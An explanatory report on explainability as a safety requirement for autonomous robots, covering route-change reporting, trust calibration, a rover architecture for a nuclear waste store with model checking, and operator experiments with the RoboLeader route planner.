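# Explainability as a safety requirement for autonomous robots: what a robot should report about its route, plan deviations and health

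## What a robot can report, to whom, and why it might be required

Explainability is a robot's ability to give people the reasons for its behaviour, such as why it left a route, why it stopped or why it cannot reach its goal. It matters most for autonomous robots, which choose many of their own actions. A person called the operator supervises them, often from far away, and can stop them, redirect them or take over. Engineers use autonomous robots in nuclear decommissioning and are developing them to inspect mines and undersea pipes, so that fewer people have to enter dangerous places. But autonomy makes robots' behaviour harder to predict, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop on building and verifying such machines.

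Suppose a wheeled robot is inspecting pipework in the basement of a chemical plant. Its planned route to a valve runs along the main corridor, but halfway along, the robot turns into a side passage. The operator, in a control room across the site, sees the turn on a map and has to decide whether to let the robot continue.

The robot could send her a status report of what happened: it has left the corridor and is heading for the valve through the side passage. It could send an explanation, which gives the reason: its laser scanner detected an obstacle across the corridor, and its rules forbid passing so close to one. It could send a confidence estimate, such as an 80 per cent chance of reaching the valve before the battery runs low. It could also keep a log of sensor readings, commands and times for somebody to read later.

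A log contains material for an explanation, but people often mistake it for the explanation itself. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) describe the trace that a robot leaves when it carries out a plan, a set of observation-action pairs, as something in which people can look for the reasons behind a choice. Someone still has to examine the trace to find those reasons. Miller (2017) makes the same distinction in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of findings on explanation from philosophy and psychology. He argues that displaying a chain of causes is not yet explaining, and that most lay users could not interpret the chain anyway. A confidence estimate does not explain anything either. An operator may use a figure such as 80 per cent to judge how much to worry, but Miller also reports that people asking why something happened get more from a cause than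 from a probability.

### How a robot plans, and where the surprises come from

A mobile robot plans its route on a map, often a costmap. *Navigation Concepts*, the documentation of the open-source navigation package Nav2, describes a costmap as a grid whose cells are unknown, free, occupied, or given a higher cost because they lie near an obstacle. Laser scanners, sonar and cameras update the grid as the robot moves. People add limits such as keep-out zones and areas with a maximum speed, and the robot's outline rules out gaps narrower than itself. Once the robot has a goal, the planner searches the grid for a path, often the one with the lowest total cost. A separate program, the controller, then moves the robot along the path, using a local map that the sensors keep up to date.

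When a robot's sensors disagree with its map, the planner may have to run again, which can change the route. Fox and colleagues describe how ROSPlan, a planning system for robots, detects this need early. It lists the facts that the current plan depends on, such as a connection between two waypoints, and alerts the planner as soon as new data change one of them. This list already contains much of an explanation because it identifies the assumption that failed.

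A plan can be non-optimal, meaning worse than another by some measure, for two reasons. First, the robot may be weighing factors that the operator does not see. Suppose it scores each metre of dry floor as 1 and each metre of wet floor as 3, and prefers the route with the lowest total. A 40-metre corridor with 20 wet metres then scores 20 × 1 + 20 × 3 = 80, while a dry 60-metre detour scores 60. The detour is 50% longer on the operator's map, but its score is 25% lower. Second, the planner may have missed a better path because it ran out of time or solved a simplified problem. According to Nav2's documentation, planners' criteria for the best path are usually simpler than reality, and a separate program, the smoother, can reduce sharp turns and move the path away from obstacles. The operator cannot tell from the map which reason applies. If the robot is avoiding a wet floor, she can learn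 something from its reason. If the planner missed a better path, there is no such reason, and a message that gave one would mislead her.

When a planner returns no path, the operator's next step depends on why. If the search ended too soon, she might give the planner more time, but if no route can reach the goal given the robot's map, body and rules, she might have to choose another goal. Nav2's *ComputePathToPose Action*, the specification of the command that requests a path, has separate error codes for running out of time, finding no feasible path, a goal in an occupied cell and a goal outside the map. Even the code for "no valid path" means only that the planner found none. Proving that none exists is harder, and Fox and colleagues point out that planners are typically not very effective at it.

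Faults can also change a robot's route. Nav2 provides recovery behaviours for a robot in trouble, which include clearing the costmap, backing up, spinning on the spot and, if all else fails, messaging a person. One example in the documentation is a perception fault that fills the map with obstacles that do not exist. A robot with that fault could leave its route just as it would for a real obstacle. The status report "route changed" would be accurate in both cases, but in the faulty one it would omit the fault, which is the most important information.

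Existing software often gives the operator little more than this. *Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation* (2026) compares path planners to black boxes that return a path or a failure message without explaining why the robot could not follow a particular route. In a forum post, *Error codes in NavigateToPose/NavigateThroughPoses*, a developer was surprised that Nav2's top-level command for driving somewhere returned no error codes, so other software could not distinguish a missing path from a space too cluttered to drive through. Developers have been filling such gaps. Macenski, in *[Nav2] Support for Error Codes and (New) Error Messages!*, announced readable messages to accompany Nav2's error codes, partly to help operators.

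### Why this rather than that

An operator who asks a robot "Why did you take the side passage?" usually has an alternative in mind. She may want to know why it didn't take the corridor, or why it didn't stop and wait for her. Mentioning the obstacle in the corridor answers only the first question, since the robot could also have waited. Philosophers call what happened the "fact" and what the person expected the "foil", and an answer that compares them is a "contrastive explanation". Miller reports that most writers in this field think every why-question has a foil, whether or not the speaker mentions it.

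In a contrastive explanation, the robot explains why it did one thing (the fact) rather than another (the foil). This is easier in one respect, because the robot needs to report only the difference between the two and can leave out every cause they share, but harder in another, because it has to work out what the foil is. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), the operator of a nuclear rover states the foil by asking why the rover went to one waypoint instead of another, but people in a hurry may leave it out.

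Fox and colleagues list six questions that a planner should be able to answer, and they fit the surprises above well. "Why did you do that?" and "why not something else?" apply to a route change. "Why is your plan more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine?" applies to a route that looks worse, and the answer may be that the robot and operator are measuring different things. "Why can't you do that?" applies to the impossible path. The remaining two ask why replanning is necessary now and why it is not. The last is easy to overlook, but an underwater vehicle slowed by a current may be well behind schedule and still have a sound plan, and an operator who does not know this may intervene unnecessarily. Replying that the action brought the robot closer to its goal is not an adequate answer to any of the six, and Fox and colleagues treat it as stating the obvious.

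### Who needs to know, and when

According to Fox and colleagues, someone who asks for an explanation wants knowledge that they lack and believe the system has. The missing knowledge differs from person to person.

The operator needs a report within seconds, short enough to act on while she does other work. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, warn that a robot that fully explained all its actions would give its user far more information than the user could absorb, and that a disaster-response team may have no time for explanations at all. A bystander has no control screen or training, and mostly wants to know in advance where the robot will go. A light projected on the floor may show him this better than a sentence would.

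The maintainer reads the report later and can take in more detail, such as which sensor was involved, which error code it gave and under what conditions. The maintainer may also be able to use material that is useless to the operator. Similarly, formal proofs that a task has no solution can be too complicated for end users but help designers find errors, according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020). A regulator deciding whether the robot may go into service needs evidence that it behaves safely across the conditions it will meet, more than an explanation of one turn in one corridor. After an accident, the investigator needs the log above all. The explanation the operator received at the time is also evidence, and the investigator has to check whether it was faithful, meaning that it named the actual cause of the behaviour. Standards and laws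 give some of these people a right to certain records or reasons.

One text will rarely serve all five. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) observes that an explanation a planner draws from its own internal model is valid only for someone who knows that model intimately. It may be useless to anyone else.

### Trust that fits the robot

Explanations are supposed to help by influencing how much people rely on the machine. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do in the situation at hand. People can also trust a machine more than its capabilities justify (over-trust) or less (under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust). Their example of over-reliance is the cruise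 ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. For the opposite problem, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits.

A complacent operator, who need not be lazy, accepts the machine's proposals without checking them carefully enough. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, traces complacency to conditions in which several tasks compete for the operator's attention. People supervising distant robots often work in those conditions.

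*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, classifies an operator's decisions by whether the machine's proposal was correct. Accepting a correct proposal is proper use, and overriding it is disuse. Accepting a wrong proposal is misuse. An operator who overrides a wrong proposal may replace it with another wrong one, which the report counts as an error. In the basement, this would mean rightly stopping the robot in the side passage and then sending it somewhere worse.

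A robot's explanations should therefore not aim to increase trust. Chen and colleagues state that people who learn more about an unreliable machine should trust it less. Miller accepts that an explainer trying to win trust might sometimes prefer a convincing explanation to the true one. Trying to win trust is dangerous when a robot's operator can prevent an accident, because a persuasive but false reason would encourage her to accept proposals she ought to reject.

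True and detailed reasons don't calibrate trust by themselves either. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 simulated missions, with help from an automated adviser that was reliable in either 65 or 90 per cent of missions, depending on the participant. Showing how the adviser had calculated its scores removed the extra disuse (rejecting correct advice) that came with low reliability, but not the extra misuse (accepting incorrect advice) that came with high reliability. Most of the participants were probably not professional operators, since the researchers recruited students and local residents, but the result should worry anyone relying on explanations as a safeguard in a robot that is nearly always right.

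### Three levels of transparency

To decide what an operator's screen should show, Chen and colleagues drew on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, which involves perceiving the elements of a changing environment, understanding what they mean together and projecting what will happen next. Their model has three matching levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind these and the constraints the agent took into account. Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, how likely success is and how uncertain these predictions are.

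For the robot in the basement, the status report belongs to level 1, the obstacle and the clearance rule to level 2, and the battery estimate to level 3. The log is outside the scheme because the scheme concerns an operator deciding in the moment. The robot does not always have to supply every level. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough, which would mean leaving out the reasons.

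*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later review of work with the model, describes a test with a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched for threats while monitoring the robot on a display. They understood the robot's reasons and predicted its next state better when the display showed all three levels than when it showed only levels 1 and 2. Showing how uncertain the information was did not help further, and the extra content did not raise their workload. Participants also reported more trust in the robot, which is an improvement only if the robot was reliable enough to justify it.

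The same review gives a good argument for level 2. An operator may have information that the robot lacks, for instance that one of its constraints no longer matters. Unless she can see that the robot used this constraint, she may never realise that its plan is worse than it needs to be.

### When an explanation is a safety requirement

An explanation becomes a safety requirement when a person's decision depends on it and a wrong decision could cause harm. Many other explanations are welcome but not needed for safety. For example, a visitor who wonders why the robot took a longer route comes to no harm if nobody answers.

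Both conditions matter. Suppose contractors are repairing a pump in the side passage. As soon as the operator learns that the robot is heading there, she can stop it, whatever its reason for turning. At that point, safety requires only a status report. A minute later she has to decide whether to send the robot back along the corridor, and now the reason matters. If the scanner mistook a cloud of steam for something solid, the corridor may be passable. If it detected a leaking drum, driving back could be the worst available choice. If the scanner is failing, she should not trust the robot on either route. She could not distinguish these three cases from a report of the route change alone.

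So the test has to be applied to each decision separately, and some decisions that look urgent fail it. If the link to a robot is too slow for anyone to intervene, explaining a swerve cannot change it, though a log may help prevent the next one. If the robot can stop and wait without harming anyone, its designers may prefer to rely on that safe state rather than on the operator's judgement. Stopping is not always safe, however. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* includes a project on a drone for inspecting underground mines, which must retrace its path and land after a failure such as a lost signal.

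Explanations also have drawbacks. Chen and colleagues expect the operator's workload to rise with the amount of information on the screen, even if good design can offset some of the increase. The infantry experiment does not establish whether this happens when someone supervises several robots at once. A message that distracts the operator from another robot at the wrong moment could contribute to an accident.

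Whether a given robot should have to explain itself therefore depends on questions that need evidence from particular robots and the people who supervise them. Do reasons lead operators to check a robot's proposals more carefully, or reassure them so that they check less? Can a planner explain why it chose a route that looks worse, even when the reason is that it missed a better one? What can a robot establish about a goal it cannot reach? When should it explain itself without being asked, and how far should people trust its estimate of its own health? How could an outsider find out whether the reason it gives is the real one? When would a prompt status report or a good log protect people just as well as an explanation?

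## A rover in a nuclear waste store: designing the robot so that it can explain

A robot can give the real reason for a route change only if its software has kept that reason. If one program interprets the camera images, another picks the route, and neither passes on what it did, an operator who asks why the robot turned may get a guess or no answer. Matt Luckcuck, Hazel Taylor and Marie Farrell propose a remedy in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, which they wrote in 2022 and posted online in 2026. They think engineers should design explainability into a robot from the start, as they do with safety. Their architecture is a template for doing so. They illustrated it with an imagined rover and left building it to future work.

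The rover patrols a nuclear waste store, where steel drums hold low-level radioactive waste. It measures radiation at a series of waypoints to help people judge whether the drums are intact. It has to keep a set distance from the drums and avoid areas of high radiation if it can.

### One component that receives everything

The rover's main decisions, such as which waypoint to visit next, come from a belief-desire-intention agent. In this kind of program, a belief is a logical statement that the program currently holds about itself or its surroundings, such as "there is an obstacle between A and B". A desire is a long-term goal, such as getting a reading from every waypoint. An intention is a goal that the program is pursuing now, such as reaching B.

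Engineers also give the agent a set of plans before the mission, each with the conditions under which it applies. One plan might be to drive to B if the way is clear, and another to drive to C if something blocks the way to B. The agent follows a plan until new information triggers a different one. Each change of plan therefore happens because a belief changed and met the conditions of another plan. Software can store both the belief and the plan in a form that a person can read. The cause of a change would be harder to identify in a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering commands.

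A second program, the Explainer, builds answers to questions. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell refer to the agent and the Explainer together as the Central Executive, a term from a psychological model of human working memory. All the rover's information goes through the Central Executive. The Explainer can store the raw sensor readings, the beliefs the agent formed from them, and the plan those beliefs triggered.

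The components send everything to the Central Executive because nobody knows in advance what the operator will ask about. If the wheel controller could swerve without sending a message to the Central Executive, the Explainer could not explain the swerve. Routing every message through one component could slow the robot down, so the design lets components exchange messages directly as long as the Central Executive receives the same information at the same time. A bumper switch could then cut the motors immediately, and the Explainer would still have a record of the stop.

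If the computer running the Central Executive fails, the rover loses both its decision-maker and its explanations, just when the operator most wants to know what happened. The paper does not discuss this weakness. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell compare their design to the "ethical black box", an earlier proposal to fit robots with something like an aircraft's flight recorder. To be useful after such a failure, the rover's store of readings and beliefs would have to survive when the program that fills it fails.

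### "Why did you go to Waypoint C instead of Waypoint B?"

In the first worked example, the rover is driving from Waypoint A to Waypoint B. The software interprets the rover's sensor readings as an obstacle, and the agent adds the belief that something is in the way. The rover has a rule against colliding with obstacles, so the agent abandons the trip to B and sends the rover to Waypoint C.

The operator asks why the rover went to C instead of B. The Explainer looks up the change of plan, the belief that triggered it and the rule that made that belief relevant. It then answers that the sensors indicate an obstacle between A and B, and that the rover is not supposed to collide with obstacles. It can find this information by tracing stored events backwards from the action, a technique that Vincent Koeman and colleagues had already developed for agents of this kind.

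The answer needs each stored item. Without the belief, the Explainer could report only that the plan had changed. Without the rule, it could mention an obstacle but not why the obstacle mattered. Without the raw reading, the operator could not tell whether there was an obstacle at all. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell suggest that the rover could send an image of the supposed obstacle with the sentence for the operator to check. The image may be the most valuable part of the answer for safety, because it gives her grounds to disagree with the explanation.

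Like the obstacle in the basement corridor, this one does not explain why the robot didn't wait. If the operator asks about that, the Explainer needs the plan the agent chose, the plans it didn't choose, and any conditions that ruled those out. Perhaps nothing ruled them out, and C came first only because an engineer listed it first. The operator would want to know this, since the engineer may not have known that a drum near C would start to leak.

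### "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?"

The other worked example is about something that has not happened. A nuclear inspector wants to be sure that the agent will not choose to break safety rules, so she questions it much as she might question a new employee. She picks Waypoint X, which is too close to a drum, and asks why the rover can't go there.

The rover has never tried to reach Waypoint X, so its log can't supply the answer, and the Explainer carries out a dry run. It passes the instruction "go to Waypoint X" to the agent, which reasons as usual about how to carry it out. The relevant plan fails because the map puts X closer to a drum than the rover is allowed to go. The agent returns this failure to the Explainer, which turns it into an answer for the inspector.

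For this, the robot needs its current map, the minimum distance, the full set of plans with their conditions, and an agent that can reason about an instruction on request. According to Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, existing agents would probably need modifying so that the Explainer can find the plan that matches the question and identify what prevents the agent from selecting it.

The dry run must not move the wheels. If the map wrongly showed no drum near X, the agent would accept the instruction. If it were still connected to the motors, it would then drive the rover towards the drum when the inspector had only asked a question. This is less of a worry before engineers attach the agent to a robot, which is when Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell expect dry runs to be extremely useful. The inspector could question the agent in a simulated store. Even a crude simulation can reveal many bugs. *Principles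 for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (Luckcuck, Fisher, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which a low-fidelity simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs a robot had shown in a field test.

A refusal can have several causes. If X is too close to a drum and the aisle leading to it is blocked, a dry run that stops at the first failed condition will report only one of them. Someone might then move the drum, only for the rover to refuse again. A better Explainer would test the remaining conditions too. It would also have to treat the radiation rule differently from the distance rule. The rover must avoid high radiation only "if it can", so radiation may be a reason to prefer another waypoint, but it does not make X forbidden. It is also much easier to establish that a rule forbids X than that no route to X exists.

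### Checking the agent's decisions in advance

A dry run tests one instruction against one set of beliefs. The inspector could ask about a hundred waypoints and still miss the unusual combination of circumstances in which the agent makes a forbidden choice. Model checking covers all the combinations. A program called a model checker works through every state a system can reach and tests whether a given property holds in all of them.

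Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell give the example of GWENDOLEN, a programming language for belief-desire-intention agents, and its model checker, Agent Java PathFinder. An engineer writes the property in a temporal logic, which can express "always" and "eventually", with extra symbols for what the agent believes or intends. For the rover, a simplified property might be:

□ (B too_close(X) → ¬ I go_to(X))

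The box means "at every moment of every run", B means "the agent believes", I means "the agent intends", and ¬ means "not". In words, whenever the agent believes that X is too close to a drum, it does not intend to go to X.

The checker then works out what the agent would do for every possible sequence of inputs. Suppose three yes-or-no facts matter at each step: whether there is an obstacle ahead, whether a drum is too close and whether radiation is high. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations per step, and 8⁴ = 4,096 sequences over four steps. If the property holds in all of them, the agent cannot make the forbidden choice within four steps. If it fails in any, engineers can study that sequence to find the mistake.

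Over twenty steps there would be more than a quintillion sequences. Checkers save much of the work by recognising states they have already visited, but according to the 2021 white paper, a system can still have too many states for the computer running the checker. This is a good reason to keep the agent small and have it make only the high-level decisions. Testers of a physical robot, by comparison, can only try a small sample of situations.

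Agent Java PathFinder checks the program that the rover will run, whereas many other methods check a simplified description of it. It does this before the mission, so it does not slow the rover down. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell also suggest translating the properties into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can judge whether the engineers proved the right thing, which may matter more to an inspector than the proof itself.

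The checker verifies only the agent's choices. If the agent believes that a drum is three metres away when it is one metre away, the agent can send the rover too close without violating the property. Wheel slip can have the same effect. The rover is safe only if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the motors do what the agent commands.

### When the beliefs are wrong

This matters as much for explanations. Suppose the "obstacle" on the way to B was a cloud of steam. The rover's answer would be faithful, because its belief in an obstacle did cause the detour, but it would mislead an operator who took it as a description of the store. She might trust it more than a bare status report, since it gives a sensible reason and cites a rule. Wording that attributes the obstacle to the sensors hints that it may not be there, and the image is a better hint.

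Several recommendations in the 2021 white paper would help. Luckcuck wrote it with Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis, of the University of Manchester, and three staff members of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates civil nuclear sites in the UK. Where a robot makes executive decisions, meaning decisions about what to do, they consider it very important that people can understand why it made a decision and can verify that it will decide correctly in all circumstances. The rover's design is largely an attempt to meet this recommendation. Three others concern information that an operator needs whether or not she asks for it.

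The robot should monitor its surroundings to check that its map is still right. If it detects a change, it could try to update the map, or alert the operator if it can't. For example, if workers have moved a drum since the last survey, the rover may refuse to visit a safe waypoint or agree to visit an unsafe one. The second mistake is worse, and the operator is unlikely to discover it by asking questions, because people rarely ask a robot why it *can* go somewhere. The white paper also recommends involving people who know the site in building such models, since the quality of the robot's plans depends on the model.

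The robot should also monitor its own health. A worker may notice that a tool feels as if it is about to break, and the white paper recommends giving robots a substitute for this sense, based on signs such as unusual noise or vibration. The need is greater in a nuclear store because radiation can damage metals, plastic insulation, lubricants and electronics. The white paper calls for engineers to work out how long each part should last at the expected dose, so that the robot's monitors can use the figures to keep the operator or the planner informed. An explanation such as "My sensors detect an obstacle" is a weaker reason if the camera is near the end of its expected life, and the operator needs the health report to know whether it is.

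Finally, a robot with unpredictable components, such as machine learning, should have monitors that keep it within a "behavioural envelope", meaning limits that engineers define in advance. For the rover, these could include a top speed, a minimum distance from drums and a list of permitted aisles. The white paper recommends that operators understand the envelope too, so that they can notice when the robot leaves it. An operator who knows that the rover must never enter aisle 4 can stop it as soon as it turns in, without waiting for an explanation, and can save her questions for behaviour that is surprising but allowed. The white paper also recommends keeping remote control as a backup, so that an operator who understands the problem can also bring the rover out.

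### What if the robot has learned its behaviour?

A more basic objection is that many robots don't have an agent with readable beliefs and plans. They use machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by a safety consultancy under contract to ONR, predicts that machine learning will be behind most of the AI the nuclear industry might deploy in the near future. It also says that current AI technologies cannot meaningfully explain why they produced a particular output, although some simpler kinds, such as decision trees, are easier for people to follow.

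Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell answer this objection through the robot's design. They leave executive decisions to the agent and confine machine learning to narrower functions, such as classifying camera images. The white paper adds that a simpler "governor", which engineers can analyse, should check a learned component's output before the robot acts on it. It also recommends using opaque methods only where they are necessary, and advises against robots that keep learning after deployment unless this is absolutely necessary.

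This approach works well for a rover that engineers are designing from scratch. It doesn't help with an existing robot in which a single network converts images into movements, because that robot has no agent to question. Some learned systems produce reasons in words, but those may not be the real reasons.

Even with machine learning confined, opacity remains in the rover's beliefs. The operator can ask why the rover went to C and get an exact answer, but if she asks why it believes there is an obstacle, the explanation ends at an image classifier that nobody can question in the same way. Inventing a justification for the classification would make things worse. Adelard maintains that explanations are appropriate only if they are correct and the operator can understand them, and finds that current "explainable AI" methods do not meet this standard. It would be better for the rover to show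 only the image and the label the classifier gave it.

Readable plans also limit the agent, which can choose only among the plans it has. Engineers often want autonomy because they can't foresee every situation. A waste store with numbered aisles and stationary drums suits prewritten plans much better than a collapsed building would. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell say the architecture should also work for agents that learn new plans, provided that the Explainer has access to them. But a proof about the old plans does not cover a new one, so engineers would have to run the model checker again before relying on it.

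### Recommendations and rules

The white paper is non-binding guidance for developers, meant to supplement existing standards, although it has three authors from ONR. ONR describes the UK's nuclear regime as goal-setting and non-prescriptive. Companies that hold nuclear site licences have to show that risks are as low as is reasonably practicable, but they have a good deal of freedom in how they do so.

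A company could therefore argue that its rover is safe without any explanations, for instance because it is too slow and light to damage a drum. But if the argument depends on an operator catching the rover's mistakes, the company has to show that she can catch them. Adelard makes the general point that human supervision is effective only if the operator can tell when to intervene and can then bring the system to a safe state. Explanations might be part of the evidence for that, which would make them a safety requirement for that rover even though no general rule requires them.

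Official interest in explainability has grown slowly. ONR (2024) set out how its approach to AI fits the five principles that the UK government had asked regulators to interpret for their own sectors. One of these principles is "appropriate transparency and explainability". ONR (2025) announced more than £260,000 of government funding for a project on AI in computer vision and data classification, to run until March 2026. The project used "sandboxing", in which regulators and industry explore possible uses of a technology together. Computer vision is the sort of learned function that would supply the rover's agent with beliefs. ONR (2026) reported afterwards that a wider range of AI uses than industry had first proposed could go ahead safely under existing regulation, and that it was finalising a handbook for future sandboxes.

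Adelard's report is more cautious about robots that plan their own movements. It distinguishes four levels of autonomy (giving information, giving advice, limited control and full autonomy) and places vehicles that plan their own routes from sensor data at the highest level. Adelard expects the nuclear industry to confine such systems to uses where every possible behaviour is safe, for example a robot in an enclosed space. The waste store is enclosed, but it is also full of radioactive drums, so enclosure alone would not make every behaviour safe. However, Adelard's doubts are largely about systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect. A company whose rover used a verified agent to make its route decisions would have more evidence to give a regulator, at least about those decisions.

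Regulators would have to define explainability before they could require it of nuclear robots. Adelard lists defining it for nuclear operations as future research. According to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency recommended setting up a group to write technical guidance, which could cover topics including explainability and safety envelopes.

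Robots are becoming part of nuclear work. In Enlit World's *Energy Transitions podcast*, Kirsty Hewitson, the director of a UK collaboration on robotics and AI for decommissioning, describes how drones and four-legged robots help site operators by collecting data and making decisions in real time. An operator might want to ask about any of these decisions.

### What people in the industry want to know

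The architecture specifies where an explanation comes from, but not its content or form. An answer could be text, speech or a picture, and the Explainer could vary the detail for different people or shorten the answer in an emergency. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell want designers to decide these things before they build the robot, by consulting everyone whose trust in it will depend on its explanations.

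For *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?* (2022), Taylor, Jay and colleagues interviewed 16 people with a stake in the nuclear sector. They presented scenarios, asked what each person would want to know, and compared the results with how people explain things to one another. Interviews like these can reveal needs that engineers would not have thought of, but they cannot show which information leads to better decisions, because people imagining an incident may ask for more information, or different information, than they could use during one.

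Preferences can mislead in other ways. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell mention two small experiments, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that named the goal of a behaviour. For some behaviours, though, it helped to name the condition that made the behaviour possible. In one of the experiments, the preferred explanations were also longer and more detailed, which may be why people liked them. If the rover reports "I went to Waypoint C to take a radiation reading", it gives a goal that may well be true, but it leaves out the obstacle, which is the one thing the operator could check.

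Testing whether the design makes a waste store safer would require building the rover and giving it to operators. Half of them could get its answers and half only status reports, on missions where some apparent obstacles were real and others were steam. The test would measure how often each group sent the rover back towards B when the way was clear and when it was blocked. Operators who received the answers might do better because they examined the image, or worse because the answer sounded reasonable and they never opened the image.

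## A convoy that proposes new routes: do reasons make operators check more or less?

An operator who gets a reason with a proposed route change might use it to check the proposal or take it as a sign that no check is needed. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two simulator experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory that examined which happens.

Each participant supervised a convoy of three vehicles (their own, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone) on a planned route through a simulated town. RoboLeader, a software agent that plans routes for a team of robots, proposed six detours per mission, four of which were right. Over three missions of about half an hour each, a participant should have accepted 12 proposals and rejected 6.

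Participants could have made every decision without RoboLeader. Icons on their map marked possible hazards ahead, such as dense fog or a bomb, and a commander sent messages to tell them whether a hazard was there or had cleared. If it had cleared, the right answer was to reject the detour. But they also had to look for enemies in the camera feeds and answer the commander's questions, while a new message arrived about every 30 seconds, sometimes meant for another unit.

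### Three versions of the message

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of RoboLeader's message, with 20 people per version in each experiment. The first version gave only RoboLeader's recommendation to change route. The second added the reason, for example "due to Potential IED" (improvised explosive device, a homemade bomb). The third also included how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information. Wright and colleagues hoped that the time would encourage participants to judge how good the information was, but did not tell them how to use the time.

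The two experiments differed in what participants knew about the detour. In the first, they knew only what they had read in the instructions, that the detour was at least as safe as the planned road. In the second, the map also showed hazards on the detour, with two pieces of information about the detour and one about the planned road. RoboLeader gave longer reasons in this experiment, covering each hazard on the map and labelling its weight in the recommendation as high, medium or low.

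Someone who accepted every proposal without looking would make 12 correct decisions out of 18. The table compares this baseline with the average participant in each group. Higher workload scores mean a more demanding task, and trust scores can range from 12 to 84.

| | Wrong proposals accepted (of 6) | Right proposals rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) | Seconds per decision | Workload | Trust |
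|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting everything | 6 | 0 | 12 | – | – | – |
| **Experiment 1** | | | | | | |
| Bare notice | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 | 7.6 | 65 | 59 |
| Reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 65 | 54 |
| Reason and time | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 | 8.1 | 61 | 62 |
| **Experiment 2** | | | | | | |
| Bare notice | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 | 10.9 | 67 | 51 |
| Reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 63 | 52 |
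| Reason and time | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 | 12.5 | 61 | 52 |

A few of these averages differ slightly elsewhere in the report, but the pattern is the same.

### The first experiment: a reason helped

People accepted 54 per cent of the wrong proposals with the bare notice, 19 per cent with the reason, and 44 per cent with the reason and time. Both differences were statistically significant. The reason did not slow people down or make them reject significantly more of the right proposals.

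The total scores are less clear. The bare-notice group made about two more correct decisions than someone who accepted everything, and the reason group made nearly four more, out of a possible six. The difference between the two groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). The lower total in the reason-and-time group could easily be due to chance.

Participants could already see the hazard on the map, so the only new information in the reason was which hazard RoboLeader was relying on. That probably helped because a proposal was wrong when the commander's messages contradicted it, and an operator who reads "potential IED" knows which message to look for. The nuclear rover's photograph of a supposed obstacle would help in the same way.

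However, a reminder from RoboLeader to check the commander's latest message before answering might have helped people catch as many mistakes as its explanation did. Neither experiment tested such a reminder, so the explanation may have helped only by prompting people to check.

### The second experiment: the benefit disappeared

When participants could see hazards on the detour, the reason made almost no difference. The bare-notice group accepted only one wrong proposal in six, so there was little room for improvement. But all three groups rejected 26 to 32 per cent of the right proposals, compared with less than 10 per cent in the first experiment. They also took three to five seconds longer to decide.

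The additional information did not help participants overall. The 95 per cent confidence interval for each group's average score included 12, the score for accepting every suggestion, so no group did clearly better than that. Participants caught more of RoboLeader's mistakes, but they lost most of the benefit by overruling it when it was right.

Wright and colleagues suspect that the display encouraged participants to reject the detour. Participants had more information about the detour than about the road they were on, which gave them more possible reasons to reject it. The researchers advise caution in comparing the experiments because the second simultaneously changed how much participants knew, which choice the information supported and how long RoboLeader's messages were.

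These results still matter for robots because an operator might overrule a planner that has weighed the hazards correctly. In the chemical plant's basement, an operator who saw several hazards listed for the side passage and only one for the corridor might send the robot back into the corridor, even if that one hazard was by far the worst.

### Were people complacent or overwhelmed?

Wright and colleagues think that showing people too little or too much of the agent's reasoning can lead them to defer to the agent. In their account, people who saw only a bare notice had little to engage them in the decision and became complacent, and adding the reason made them more engaged. Adding the time as well introduced ambiguity and made the decision harder, so people went back to deferring.

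Eye movements give this account some support. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) compared where participants looked on the screen with the decisions they made. They concluded that the bare-notice group was probably complacent, while the reason-and-time group was more likely struggling to take in the information.

The second experiment supports this account only weakly. People given a bare notice accepted only slightly more wrong proposals than people given a reason. Adding the time again raised wrong acceptances, from 0.90 to 1.50, but the difference was not significant, and the group shown the time had the highest total score by a tiny margin. The experiments had 20 people per group and were designed to detect medium-to-large effects, so they could have missed a smaller one.

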